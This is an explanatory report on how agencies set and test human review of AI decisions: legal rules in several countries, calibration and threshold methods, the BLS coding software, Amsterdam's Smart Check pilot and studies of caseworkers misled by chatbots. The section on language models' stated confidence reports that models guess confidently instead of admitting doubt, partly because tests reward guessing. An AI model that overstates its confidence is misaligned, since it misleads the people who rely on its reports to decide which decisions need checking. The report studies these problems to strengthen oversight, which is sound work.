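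The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter a contract. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, the law would leave people without an explanation of their score. SCHUFA would have no duty to give one because it made no decision, and the lender could not give one because it didn't know the method.

The same reasoning could apply to a welfare office that buys fraud scores from a contractor and suspends nearly everyone with a high score. It is less clear how far this reasoning extends to an agency that calculates its own scores, because the claimant can ask one organisation about both the score and the decision.

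How strongly officials draw on a score is a question of fact, and an agency could measure it with the experiment suggested for OMB's "principal basis" test. The Court did not set a percentage above which officials count as drawing strongly on a score.

DLA Piper, an international law firm, warns that a tool meant to support decisions can in effect make them when staff handle large volumes of cases. It recommends that organisations record and analyse overrides and look for patterns of disagreement.

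### "Meaningful human involvement" in Britain

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. To judge whether involvement is meaningful, an organisation must consider, among other things, how far it reached the decision through profiling.

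The Act makes automation easier, though strict limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. An agency may automate most other significant decisions if it tells the person affected and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The minimum for these decisions is therefore human review on request.

*Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by London's public-sector innovation office (LOTI) and the law firm Shoosmiths, describes the same two functions of review as the Dutch authority does. It adds that many decisions not classed as automated still need human review under other rules, and that review should be timely, meaningful and competent.

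A British agency can avoid the extra safeguards for automated decisions by claiming that its staff are meaningfully involved, so it has an incentive to make that claim, just as an American agency has an incentive to avoid the high-impact label. Suppose a council's housing officers approve 300 refusals made by software each day, spending about a minute on each. The council could call this meaningful involvement, but it would have trouble defending the claim if a test showed that the officers reversed only one in 20 wrongful refusals.

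Ministers can make regulations specifying whether particular kinds of involvement count as meaningful. Kennedys' *The UK DUA Act's Reform Pillars*, a law firm's guide to the Act, advises organisations to watch for these regulations. The ICO published draft guidance on 31 March 2026, according to the law firm Stevens & Bolton, and it was still a draft when the ICO assessed its likely impact in May. According to that assessment, the guidance clarifies what a solely automated decision is and what each of the four safeguards means. Neither the Act nor the ICO's existing description of tokenistic review sets a minimum catch rate for agencies.

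### What Australian agencies disclose

Australia's information commissioner studied disclosure, which comes before any outside check on review levels. In October 2025 the commissioner's office looked at the websites of 23 federal agencies that had legal authority to use automated decision-making. A law firm's summary on Mondaq gives the results for the section where agencies must publish information about their functions and decisions:

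- 17% of the agencies, or four, disclosed that they used automated decision-making
- 39%, or nine, referred to it but did not confirm that they used it
- 43%, or ten, did not mention it.

None of the 23 agencies had published a policy or guidelines on the subject, although the Robodebt commission had recommended plain-language explanations. Some of the agencies whose websites did not mention automation may not use their powers to automate, and a review of websites cannot establish whether they do. But a claimant could not have learned from most of the websites whether software had helped decide their case, let alone how carefully anyone had checked the decision.

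The commissioner recommended that agencies list the decisions for which they use automation and publish their principles for using it. From 10 December 2026, a separate privacy law requires an organisation's privacy policy to disclose any use of software to make, or do much of the work behind, decisions with serious consequences for individuals. An agency can satisfy both without saying who reviews the decisions or how many errors the reviewers correct.

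### New York and Montana

American states can set their own rules for the agencies that run unemployment insurance and many other benefits. New York's LOADinG Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2024, originally barred state agencies from using automated systems to deliver public assistance unless the systems were subject to "continued and operational meaningful human review". Reviewers had to understand the system's risks and limits, be trained to use it, and have authority to change its decisions.

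The legislature amended the law in early 2025, apparently removing most of this. The remaining provisions mainly cover an inventory of the state's AI systems and rules on tools that agencies use for employment decisions. Descriptions of the law from 2024 may therefore overstate what it now requires for benefits.

Montana has a simpler rule. House Bill 178, enacted in 2025, limits how state and local government can use AI and requires a person in an appropriate position of responsibility to review certain AI decisions and recommendations. That person must review every output the law covers, but the law doesn't specify how the agency should check their work.

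### Can the stakes alone set the level?

Most of these governments require more review when a mistake would do more harm. The EDPS similarly recommends formal and fail-safe oversight where the risk to people's rights is high, and lighter arrangements where it is low.

An agency can judge from the stakes how bad a mistake would be, but not how often the system makes one or whether a reviewer would notice. Two systems that decide the same disability benefit would fall into the same EU category even if one were wrong in 2% of cases and the other in 20%. Canada's questionnaire also covers the algorithm and the data, but according to the Treasury Board Secretariat's description of the scoring, no section measures how many errors reviewers correct.

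Poor review can do more harm when the stakes are higher. Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions about disability benefits and gets 500 wrong. Reviewers check them all, catching 40% of the wrong decisions and wrongly overturning 3% of the correct ones. They correct 200 mistakes but introduce 285, so 85 more people end up with a wrong decision. The agency has more reason to fix or replace this review procedure if the benefit is someone's only income than if the decision is about a parking permit, but a rule based on stakes alone would require the agency to keep it.

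The opposite mistake is also possible. Canada allows a Level II system to operate without a human reviewer, even if it makes thousands of moderate errors that a clerk could correct in seconds.

Defenders of these rules can reply that a government knows the stakes before it has any data. Officials planning a disability benefit system know that a wrongful refusal could leave someone unable to pay rent, but they don't know the error rate of a system they haven't built. If lawmakers waited for measurements, there would be no rule for the period when mistakes are hardest to predict. An agency can also choose a test set that makes its system look accurate more easily than it can deny that disability benefits matter. And a test of a few hundred cases may miss a rare but disastrous error.

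This is a good reason to base the starting level of review on the stakes, but it is weaker once the system is running, because the agency can then obtain reference decisions and test its reviewers. Canada already requires a second questionnaire before launch and scheduled updates afterwards, so it could ask for the catch rate and the wrongful overturn rate at those points. The EU could ask for the same figures when deployers update their Article 27 assessments.

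An agency should also collect more evidence when the stakes are higher. A small test might be enough for parking permits, but an agency that decides disability benefits should test more cases and should not reduce review just because an early sample contained few errors.

None of these rules appears to require an agency to measure how accurately its reviewers correct AI outputs. The last column of the table gives the nearest equivalent.

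| Rule | What sets the review level | Minimum human role | Closest requirement to measuring reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's directive | Score on a questionnaire about risk and mitigation | A person makes the final decision at Levels III and IV | Outside experts examine the system from Level II, but need not test reviewers |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14, 26 and 27 | Whether the use is on the high-risk list, then its risks, autonomy and context | People can oversee, override and stop the system | Overseers must be competent, and public bodies describe the oversight measures |
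| GDPR, Article 22 | Whether a significant decision is solely automated | Meaningful intervention, or a legal exception with safeguards | None, though *SCHUFA* makes reliance on a score a question of fact |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Whether human involvement is meaningful | Human intervention on request, for automated decisions | The agency considers how far profiling produced the decision |
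| Australia's disclosure rules | They do not set one | None | None |
| New York's LOADinG Act, as first signed | Whether the system affects public assistance, rights or safety | Continued meaningful human review | Reviewers need training and an understanding of the system |
| Montana's House Bill 178 | Whether the AI output is of a kind the law covers | A responsible person reviews the output | None |

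## How can an agency tell which AI decisions need review?

An agency can test whether the AI system's stated confidence tends to be higher when its outputs are right than when they are wrong. If so, staff can spend their time on the outputs with low confidence. This test helps the agency find likely errors, which it can't identify from the stakes of a decision alone.

### The sample and the reference decisions

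The test needs a random sample of real cases similar to those the system will handle. Managers should not pick the cases, because they may prefer tidy ones. Appealed cases are also unrepresentative. If a group of applicants is small, the agency can sample a larger share of that group's cases, then give each one less weight when it calculates overall figures.

Qualified staff then decide each case without seeing the AI output. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) did this for software that reads short descriptions of workplace accidents and assigns codes for the worker's occupation, the injury and its cause. *Deep neural networks for worker injury autocoding* (Measure, 2017) describes how the bureau drew 1,000 random cases and hid their existing codes. Three experts in different regions coded each case without discussing it or looking at earlier work. Experts in the national office then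 settled any disagreements.

Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid (2026), in *EnterpriseVal*, propose a similar procedure for companies that test generative AI, with two further precautions. The company sets its pass marks before it sees any results, so nobody can lower a mark to fit the score. It also keeps the model, its instructions and the human roles around it unchanged during the test, and treats any later change as a reason to test again.

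Reference decisions take a lot of staff time. Ali and colleagues use a statistical correction that reduces how many a test needs. Suppose a licensing office has a second AI model mark 3,000 outputs, and it finds 8% wrong. Staff mark a random 300 of the same outputs and find 10% wrong, while the second model finds 7% of those 300 wrong. The office adds the three-point difference to the 8% and reports an error rate of 11%. The correction removes the second model's bias however poor that model is, but the estimate is less precise if the model is poor.

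### A test of 4,000 renewals

The fictional benefits agency draws 4,000 past renewals at random, runs its tool on them and compares the recommendations with reference decisions. It groups the recommendations into three bands by stated confidence. All the figures are invented.

| Confidence band | Cases | Mean stated confidence | Wrong | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 2,000 | 98% | 60 | 97% | 1 point |
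| Middle | 1,200 | 90% | 180 | 85% | 5 points |
| Low | 800 | 70% | 280 | 65% | 5 points |
| All | 4,000 | 90% | 520 | 87% | 3 points |

The tool is overconfident in every band, but its confidence still helps identify which decisions are more likely to be wrong. It is wrong in 3% of high-band cases, 15% of middle-band cases and 35% of low-band cases, so a low-band case is almost 12 times as likely to contain an error as a high-band case.

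Another random sample would have given slightly different figures. The 95% confidence interval for the high band's error rate runs from about 2.3% to 3.8%. The method used to calculate this range captures the true rate in about 95 of every 100 samples. Half of the agency's 100,000 renewals a year would fall in this band, so it should expect about 1,500 wrong recommendations there each year, and plausibly between 1,150 and 1,900. If the agency had tested only 100 high-band cases and found three errors, the interval would have run from about 1% to 8.5%, too wide for the agency to promise much about the error rate.

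### Expected calibration error and the Brier score

Expected calibration error combines the gaps between confidence and accuracy into one number. The tester takes the gap in each band, ignores whether it is positive or negative, and averages the gaps, weighting each band by its share of the cases:

expected calibration error = Σ (*n*ᵦ / *N*) × |accuracyᵦ − confidenceᵦ|

Here *n*ᵦ is the number of cases in band *b* and *N* is the total. For the agency's tool, the result is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.2 × 5, or 3 points.

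The result depends on how the tester draws the bands, because opposite errors within a band cancel out. If half the cases in a band are five points overconfident and the other half five points underconfident, the band's gap is zero. An agency should therefore publish the table along with the single number.

The Brier score is calculated from individual outputs, without sorting them into bands. For each output, the tester takes the stated confidence as a number between 0 and 1, subtracts 1 if the output was right or 0 if it was wrong, and squares the result. The score is the average over all outputs, and lower is better. Confident mistakes raise the score the most. A wrong output with 98% confidence adds about 0.96 to the total before averaging, while a right one adds 0.0004.

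If every output had its band's mean confidence, the agency's tool would score about 0.100. A tool that made the same recommendations but assigned 87% confidence to every case would score about 0.113. The agency's lower score is only slightly better because its tool is quite often wrong even when its confidence is fairly high.

### Why good calibration is not enough

A tool that gives 87% confidence for every case, and is right 87% of the time, has an expected calibration error of zero. But its confidence scores can't help an agency choose which cases to review, because any threshold would either send every case to staff or let every decision take effect without review.

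The agency could also improve its own tool's calibration, though not its accuracy, by relabelling the confidence bands from 98% to 97%, 90% to 85% and 70% to 65%. Expected calibration error in this sample would fall to zero, but the same 520 recommendations would still be wrong. The corrected figures would help the agency choose a threshold, but claimants would be no better off until the agency acted on them.

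A system can be accurate but badly calibrated. If a tool is right 99% of the time but assigns 80% confidence to every decision, its calibration error is 19 percentage points. A rule that sends decisions below 90% confidence to staff would then make them review every decision, although only 1% are wrong. An agency has to report calibration and error rates separately, then decide how many errors it can accept given the stakes.

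### When one band contains two groups

In the agency's high band, 200 applicants sent documents in a language other than English. The tool was wrong in 20 of these cases (10%), compared with 40 of the other 1,800 (2.2%). The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, since the 95% intervals, roughly 7% to 15% and 1.6% to 3%, do not overlap.

If the tool reports 98% confidence for both groups, it is overconfident by eight points for applicants with non-English documents and almost perfectly calibrated for everyone else. Across the whole band, the gap between confidence and accuracy is only one point. A threshold that releases the high band would therefore work well for most applicants but expose those with non-English documents to more than four times the error rate of the others.

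The agency could send every file with non-English documents to a caseworker, whatever the tool's confidence. Staff would then review about 5,000 more files a year, including about 500 with wrong recommendations. But these applicants would wait longer, so the agency should also look for the cause of the errors. If the tool misreads translated payslips, better translation might remove both the errors and the delay.

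An agency can find such a problem only if the group is in its sample. *Automated Coding of Worker Injury Narratives* (Measure 2014), which reports an earlier test of the BLS software, left out cases from Puerto Rico because they tend to be in Spanish. That was reasonable for a first experiment, but the reported accuracy does not measure how well the software codes Spanish descriptions. The bureau later rebuilt the software on a language model trained on text from the internet. *OSS in the Federal Statistical System* (Oh 2024) still listed measuring any bias inherited from that text as future work.

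If an agency checks 20 groups using a 95% standard, about one will look different by chance even if the system treats them all alike. The agency should therefore name the groups it has most reason to worry about before the test, and check any surprising result with new cases.

### Choosing a review threshold

Selective classification lets a system decide only the cases it is confident about. The agency compares the share of cases the system decides with the error rate among them.

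| What the agency releases | Share of cases released | Errors released | Error rate among released cases | Share of all errors sent to staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High band only | 50% | 60 | 3% | 88% |
| High and middle bands | 80% | 240 | 7.5% | 54% |
| Everything | 100% | 520 | 13% | 0% |

The half of the files that caseworkers review contains 88% of the errors, whereas a random half would contain only about 50%. *Automated coding of Standard Industrial and Occupational Classifications (SIC/SOC)*, from the Data Science Campus at Britain's Office for National Statistics, makes a similar comparison for software that codes jobs and industries. It reports the share of entries the software codes and, separately, its accuracy on those entries.

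The average error rate among released cases can be misleading. Suppose the agency accepts an error rate of up to 8%. The high and middle bands together pass at 7.5%, but only because the high band is accurate enough to offset a 15% error rate in the middle band. Before lowering a threshold, the agency should check the error rate among the extra cases it would release.

An agency can set the threshold in a more principled way by comparing costs. Let *p* be the probability that an output is right, *L* the cost of a wrong decision and *r* the cost of a review. If reviewers corrected every error and introduced none, review would be worthwhile whenever (1 − *p*) × *L* is more than *r*, so the threshold for *p* would be 1 − *r*/*L*. For example, if a review costs $20 and a wrong decision costs $400, staff should review every case where the output has less than a 95% chance of being right.

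Different mistakes may need different thresholds. If a review costs $20, a wrongful refusal costs $1,000 and a wrongful award costs $200, the threshold is 98% for recommended refusals and 90% for recommended awards. The agency should count the claimant's losses as well as its own. A wrongful award can also hurt the claimant if the agency later demands the money back. No test can determine these costs, so officials should record the ones they assumed.

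The formula also requires the true probability of a right answer, so the agency should use the accuracy it measured in each band and group rather than the tool's stated confidence. For high-band files with non-English documents, the formula would favor releasing recommended refusals without review if the agency used the tool's stated confidence of 98%. At the measured accuracy of 90%, those refusals clearly need review.

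Reviewers miss some errors, which makes review less valuable. If they catch only half, and never change a correct output to a wrong one, the threshold in the $400 example falls from 95% to 90%. The agency can't calculate its own threshold until it has tested its reviewers.

In practice, an agency may set the threshold according to how many staff it has. If the fictional agency had enough staff for only 20,000 reviews a year, it would send caseworkers the low band and release all other decisions, 7.5% of which would be wrong. That may be the best use of a small team, but the agency should then say that its budget determined the threshold and publish the resulting error rate.

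### Thresholds with a statistical guarantee

A threshold can look safe in one sample by chance. The simplest protection is to judge each band by the upper end of its confidence interval. For example, if the agency accepts an error rate of at most 3.5%, the high band's measured rate of 3% is acceptable, but its upper limit of 3.8% is too high. The agency would then need a larger sample or a stricter threshold. It should also check the threshold on a second sample, especially if it picked the best of dozens.

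Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in 2022, allows for chance when choosing the threshold. The agency sets a limit on the share of all cases in which the system releases a wrong output. For each possible threshold, it counts the test cases in which the system would release a wrong output, adds one, and divides by the number of test cases plus one. It then uses the lowest threshold whose result is within the limit.

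Suppose the fictional agency sets the limit at 2%. Releasing the high band gives (60 + 1) / (4,000 + 1), or 1.5%, which is within the limit. Adding the middle band raises this to (240 + 1) / (4,000 + 1), or 6%, so the agency releases only the high band. If it repeated the whole procedure many times with new samples, the system would on average release a wrong output in no more than 2% of future cases.

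The guarantee depends on several assumptions, and an agency that relies on it should state them:

- Future cases come from the same mix as the test cases. A new benefit rule or an updated model breaks this assumption.
- The reference decisions are right.
- The limit applies to all cases together. It does not protect applicants with non-English documents unless the agency tests them separately, with enough cases.
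- The guarantee is an average over many possible samples, so one unlucky sample can still produce a threshold that lets too many errors through. Related methods instead keep the error rate below the limit with a chosen probability, such as 95%, but they usually release fewer cases.

The limit is also easy to misread because the method divides the errors in released outputs by all 4,000 cases, not by the 2,000 released. The agency's high band therefore meets the limit even though 3% of its released outputs are wrong. A system that released only 2% of cases and got them all wrong would still comply. The error rate among released cases is usually more relevant to the person who receives a decision.

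### Automatic coding at the Bureau of Labor Statistics

The BLS software is a good public example of a threshold based on measurement. The bureau's survey collects about 300,000 injury descriptions a year, and the initial coding alone once took staff an estimated 25,000 hours. In 2017, Measure compared a new neural network with the bureau's manual process, using the experts' settled codes as the reference.

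| Code | Accuracy of the manual process | Accuracy of the neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 68.3% | 78.6% |
| Nature of injury | 80.4% | 91.1% |
| Part of body | 84.4% | 91.9% |
| Event | 52.4% | 69.8% |
| Source of injury | 62.8% | 75.8% |
| Secondary source | 79.4% | 85.0% |

The manual codes had already passed automated checks and reviews by other staff, yet almost half of the event codes were wrong. If the bureau had assumed that human coding was correct, it would have sent staff many cases that the software coded better.

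*Autocoding the Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses* describes how the bureau chose its confidence threshold by testing every value from 0 to 100%. For each value, the bureau used the software's code above the threshold and the human code below it, then compared the combined set with the experts' answers. It looked for the threshold that gave the best overall quality. If the software is 60% confident about an event code, for example, sending the case to staff makes the results worse if they get only half of such cases right. The method works because the software's probabilities roughly matched how often it was right.

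The Bureau of Labor Statistics expanded automation slowly. In 2014 the software assigned 26% of occupation codes and no other types of code. By 2019 it assigned about 85% of all codes, according to the bureau. In 2020 staff coded every case that mentioned "covid" or "corona" by hand, because the software's training data included no such cases. The share of occupation codes assigned automatically fell from 90% to 65% that year. After the bureau added COVID-19 cases to the training data, the software could assign about 92% of all codes for 2021 and 2022.

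In 2023 the Bureau of Labor Statistics adopted a new classification of injuries. According to its table *Percent of SOII codes automatically assigned by survey year*, the share of codes assigned automatically fell from 95% to 72% for the nature of the injury, while it rose from 83% to 89% for occupations, which have a separate classification. The bureau gives no reason in the table, but the pattern is what one would expect if the software was less confident about the changed categories. In that case, the threshold would have moved work back to people without anyone noticing the problem first. An agency can't count on this, because a poorly calibrated system may stay confident when the rules change.

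Other statisticians have set the threshold to keep errors below a maximum rate. AIML4OS, a European project on machine learning in official statistics, chose a threshold of 0.91 for its text-matching step, which kept errors below 3–4%, about the rate for manual coding. At that threshold, its system could automatically code only 13% of industry entries and 38% of occupation entries.

A benefits agency can copy the bureau's method more safely than its objective of the highest overall accuracy. A wrong injury code slightly distorts a national table, and opposite mistakes may cancel out. But a wrongful award to one person does not make up for a wrongful refusal to another, so a benefits agency needs to weigh each kind of error separately.

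### When experts disagree about the right answer

The bureau's regional experts agreed with each other only 70.4% of the time on average. Some descriptions had no obvious code. For example, an employer might write "firefighter/paramedic", but the bureau has separate codes for the two jobs. A national expert decided that two of the 1,000 cases could not be given a reliable occupation code, so the bureau left them out of that part of the test.

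Benefits cases can be just as ambiguous, such as when staff must decide whether two people live together as a couple. If qualified staff often disagree about such cases, the problem is in the agency's rules, and neither a better model nor more review will solve it. Ali and colleagues would use a measure only if graders reach a Cohen's kappa of at least 0.6. Below that, they would revise the grading instructions without changing the system. The 0.6 threshold is a convention, but requiring agreement is sound because an error rate means little when the answer depends on who did the grading.

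Disputed cases are often the ones that most need human review, so the agency should not simply drop them. It can report the system's error rate separately for cases where staff agreed from the start and cases where someone had to break a tie. High system confidence in the disputed cases is itself a warning sign.

Reference decisions can also be plainly wrong. If staff make mistakes in 1% of 2,000 easy cases, even a perfect system will appear to have made 20 errors. Testers should recheck the cases where the system and the reference decision differ, along with a random sample of the cases where they agree. Rechecking only the differences makes the system look better than it is, because testers never find the cases where both are wrong in the same way.

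In the 2014 BLS test, Measure counted a code as correct if it matched the one the bureau had originally assigned. He later compared original codes from the same survey year with the experts' settled answers and found that almost a third of the occupation codes were wrong. An agency that uses its old decisions as the reference may be testing how well the system reproduces old mistakes.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

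Amsterdam's welfare applications show how a score can lose its meaning between training and use. The city wanted a model called Smart Check to choose which applications to investigate, so that it could investigate fewer people and find more faulty applications among them. The model used 15 pieces of information, such as a person's assets and earlier benefits, and flagged applications with a risk score above 0.56. The city gave journalists the code and ran their tests on its data, and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes the results.

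The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. More than half of those cases were labelled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. A model trained on such cases scores applications as if faults were common. For example, if exactly half of the training cases were faulty, only 7% of real applications were, and nothing else differed, then by Bayes' rule an application with a score of 0.56 would have about a 9% chance of being faulty. The real figure could be quite different, because 7% is the share caseworkers flagged, not the share with faults. Either way, the city could not read the score as a probability without checking it against ordinary applications.

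Amsterdam tested the model before using it. Experts re-examined recent applications that the model had flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. They found the model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. The city then changed the weights of the training cases, which removed most of that difference. In internal tests, the model also seemed 20% more accurate than caseworkers, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

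The live pilot in 2023 covered nearly 1,600 applications and contradicted these results. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had and was no better at finding applications that deserved investigation. Its bias had also reversed, and it was now more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Lighthouse Reports concludes that the threshold was too low and that the city could easily have raised it, but the low threshold does not explain the new bias. The city stopped the pilot that November.

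The sources disagree about how well the pilot could compare the model with staff. Lighthouse Reports states that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so no direct comparison was possible. According to the Pulitzer Center article, a person reviewed the same applications at the same time as the model. The city's *Researchworthiness* entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register says that employees checked each flagged application before a full investigation. The entry still claims that the model judges applications better than staff, although the city has listed the system as out of use.

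Amsterdam's data on its original model, before the city changed the weights, also show that "equally accurate for both groups" can mean several things.

| Question | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Of the people flagged, how many were flagged wrongly? | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Of the people whose applications did not need investigation, how many were flagged? | 25.9% | 43.9% |
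| Of the whole group, how many were flagged wrongly? | 13.7% | 17.7% |

The model was harder on Dutch applicants by the first measure and harder on everyone else by the other two. When two groups differ in the share of their applications that are faulty, an imperfect model generally can't make all of these figures equal. Calibration within each group is closest to the first measure, since it means that a flag or score has the same meaning for everyone. Amsterdam chose the third measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Either choice is defensible, but an agency should choose before it sees the results and explain its choice.

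Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, argued that such testing could never be enough. A model could be fair to migrants and to women on average yet unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain postcodes. He is right that no sample is large enough to check every combination, but his objection also applies to caseworkers. When Amsterdam tested its existing process, it found that caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, and it returned to that process when the pilot ended.

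### Outcomes the agency never sees

Smart Check's training data came only from people the city had already investigated. Nobody had established whether anyone else's application was faulty. This is common in fraud detection, where investigators learn nothing about the cases they don't open. An agency that measures accuracy only on investigated cases can't count the faulty applications it missed, and a model trained on those cases may copy the investigators' habits.

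An agency can estimate how many cases its model misses by checking a random sample of those it didn't flag. Suppose an office receives 10,000 applications and a model flags 500. Investigators check all 500 and find 150 faulty. They also check a random 100 of the other 9,500 and find two faulty. Each sampled case represents 95 unflagged cases, so the office estimates that the model missed 190 faulty applications. The model therefore flagged 150 of about 340 faulty applications, or fewer than half.

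Two errors in 100 cases is too little evidence for a precise estimate. The model could plausibly have missed anywhere from about 50 to 670 faulty applications, and the office would need a larger random sample to narrow that range. But without the extra 100 checks, the office might have assumed that the model had found them all.

Random checks burden the people selected, especially if investigators ask for bank statements or visit homes. The office can reduce this burden by examining only documents it already holds, and by promising that the test itself won't affect anyone's benefit, as Amsterdam did before its pilot. A check limited to existing documents will miss some faults that a full investigation would find, so the office should say which kind it used.

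### Can agencies trust a language model's stated confidence?

The BLS software calculates a probability for every possible code and picks the most likely one. A tool built on a chatbot-style language model may instead state a confidence level when asked, but it writes "95%" the same way it writes any other text, and nothing in that process ensures that the number matches its accuracy. Developers can also calculate a figure from the probabilities the model assigns to its words, or run a case several times and count how often the answers agree. These methods may give different figures, so an agency has to test the one its threshold will use.

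Agencies have reason to be cautious about using a model's stated confidence to decide which decisions need review. For *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan and colleagues (2025) asked leading models 2,500 difficult academic questions and had them state their confidence in each answer. The models were often confident when they were wrong, with calibration errors above 70 points on a measure that gives extra weight to large gaps between confidence and accuracy. The questions were ones that earlier models had failed, which makes overconfidence look worse than it would be on a benefits office's routine files. Newer models have also replaced the ones tested.

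*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes models' guessing to the way they are tested. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that guesses scores better than one that admits doubt. The paper also cites OpenAI's results for GPT-4. The probabilities it gave its answers matched its accuracy closely after the first stage of training, but less closely after later training meant to make it more useful.

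Kalai and colleagues suggest telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a set level, and deducting points for mistakes. If the level is 90%, a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses nine and "I don't know" scores zero, so guessing raises the model's expected score only when its chance of being right is above 90%. An agency could score competing products this way before buying one, using a level that reflects the consequences of its own decisions.

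Ali and colleagues go further and never use a system's assessment of itself to decide whether it passes. That rule is sensible for approving a system, but an agency can still use stated confidence to sort cases once a test has shown that it is informative. As with any other tool, the agency tests this by grouping outputs by confidence and comparing them with reference decisions. If a model gives 95% for nearly every case, almost all cases will fall into one group, and the agency will need another way to choose which to review, such as by document type or recommended outcome.

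The agency should also run each test case more than once, because a language model may give different answers to the same question. Ali and colleagues cite a test of AI agents in which a system that succeeded 60% of the time on a single try might succeed on all eight tries only 25% of the time. If a claimant's file gets 96% confidence on one run and 88% on the next, and the threshold for release without review is 95%, whether a caseworker reviews the file depends largely on chance.

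## Do human reviewers catch the errors?

A confidence threshold can send the riskiest files to caseworkers, but claimants gain only if the caseworkers correct the wrong outputs and leave the right ones alone. In recent experiments, reviewers often failed at both. The results vary widely with the task and the people, so an agency can use them to learn what tends to go wrong, but not to determine its own catch rate.

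### Caseworkers and a chatbot in Los Angeles

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) describes the recent experiment that most closely resembles work in a benefits office. Between May and July 2025, the researchers gave 125 caseworkers 45 multiple-choice questions about SNAP, the US programme that helps low-income households buy food. The caseworkers worked for nonprofits that help people apply. Experts who had audited SNAP cases for two states verified the correct answers.

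A control group of 31 caseworkers saw only the questions. The other 94 also saw a suggested answer from a chatbot. The researchers controlled which suggestions were correct, so the chatbot's accuracy ranged from 53% for some participants to 100% for others.

Caseworkers scored 49% without the chatbot's suggestions and an average of 70% with them. Those whose chatbot was 80–93% accurate scored 73%. Those whose chatbot was 96–100% accurate scored only 76%, though they would have scored at least 96% by accepting every suggestion.

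Gosciak and colleagues also compared answers to 35 questions on which at least some participants had seen a wrong suggestion.

| Difficulty | Correct answers with no suggestion | With a wrong suggestion | With a correct suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75% | 29.7% | 85.4% |
| Medium | 53.9% | 22.2% | 79.1% |
| Hard | 22.4% | 13.2% | 67.7% |
| All 35 questions | 38% | 18.5% | 72.9% |

If a caseworker's answer is treated as a review of the chatbot's, the catch rate on these questions was 18.5% and the wrongful overturn rate was about 27%. The results on the easy questions are the most worrying. The control group answered three-quarters of them correctly, so most caseworkers presumably knew the rule, but fewer than a third of answers were right after a wrong suggestion. The caseworkers also had little idea how accurate their chatbot was. The correlation between its perceived and actual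 accuracy was 0.04, where 0 means no relationship.

An agency should not adopt 18.5% as an estimate for its own staff. The researchers deliberately made the questions hard and asked participants not to look anything up. Nonprofit caseworkers deal with a dozen or more programmes, while an agency's eligibility workers have more training on SNAP and fewer other programmes to learn. About 37% of participants failed an attention check, though the researchers kept their answers because caseworkers get distracted on the job too. Because the study used random assignment, it does establish that the wrong suggestions caused mistakes that people would otherwise have avoided.

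Better models will give fewer wrong suggestions, but they still give some. On Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026), a test of how well AI helps people with SNAP, the best model scored 76.93% in October 2026. Gosciak and colleagues measured 85% for the working chatbot that inspired their experiment, but on different questions, so the two scores can't show whether chatbots have improved.

### Bias towards the machine and against it

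Automation bias explains only some of these mistakes, since the caseworkers also rejected good suggestions. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares how often people follow incorrect advice and reject correct advice, using 1,592 members of the American public and a sample of cadets from the US Military Academy at West Point. The public followed incorrect advice in 9.0% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. The cadets were less prone to automation bias than the public, but they did not seem more willing to follow good advice.

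An agency that warns its staff only about trusting the machine too much could cause them to overturn more correct decisions. It needs to measure how often reviewers accept wrong decisions and how often they overturn correct ones before it decides which error to reduce.

Some earlier experiments on public decisions found no automation bias. Participants judged teachers using a prediction that contradicted other evidence, and they did not defer to an algorithm's prediction more than to a human expert's. But in a second experiment, with 904 people, participants were more willing to follow a prediction that matched a stereotype about the teacher's ethnic group. This is the selective adherence that NIST warns about. A third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. It took place soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities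 relied on an algorithm that produced discriminatory results, and the publicity may have made officials more careful.

The civil servants' result is encouraging because they were the kind of people who review AI outputs. But they were answering a survey shortly after a national scandal, so the result is weak evidence of how they would review files on an ordinary day, after already working through dozens.

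### Can reviewers correct a discriminatory system?

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports a European Commission Joint Research Centre study of whether professionals would resist biased recommendations. The researchers recruited 1,411 human resources or banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs for a job or a loan.

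The researchers divided the participants into three groups. One group of 460 people chose without AI. Another 474 people received recommendations from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality. The remaining 477 received recommendations from a "generic" model that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers told these participants that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate, and showed them on screen how each characteristic affected an applicant's grade.

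Participants followed the two models equally often. The fair model reduced gender bias in the final choices but not nationality bias, and some participants overrode its recommendations to suit their own preferences. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

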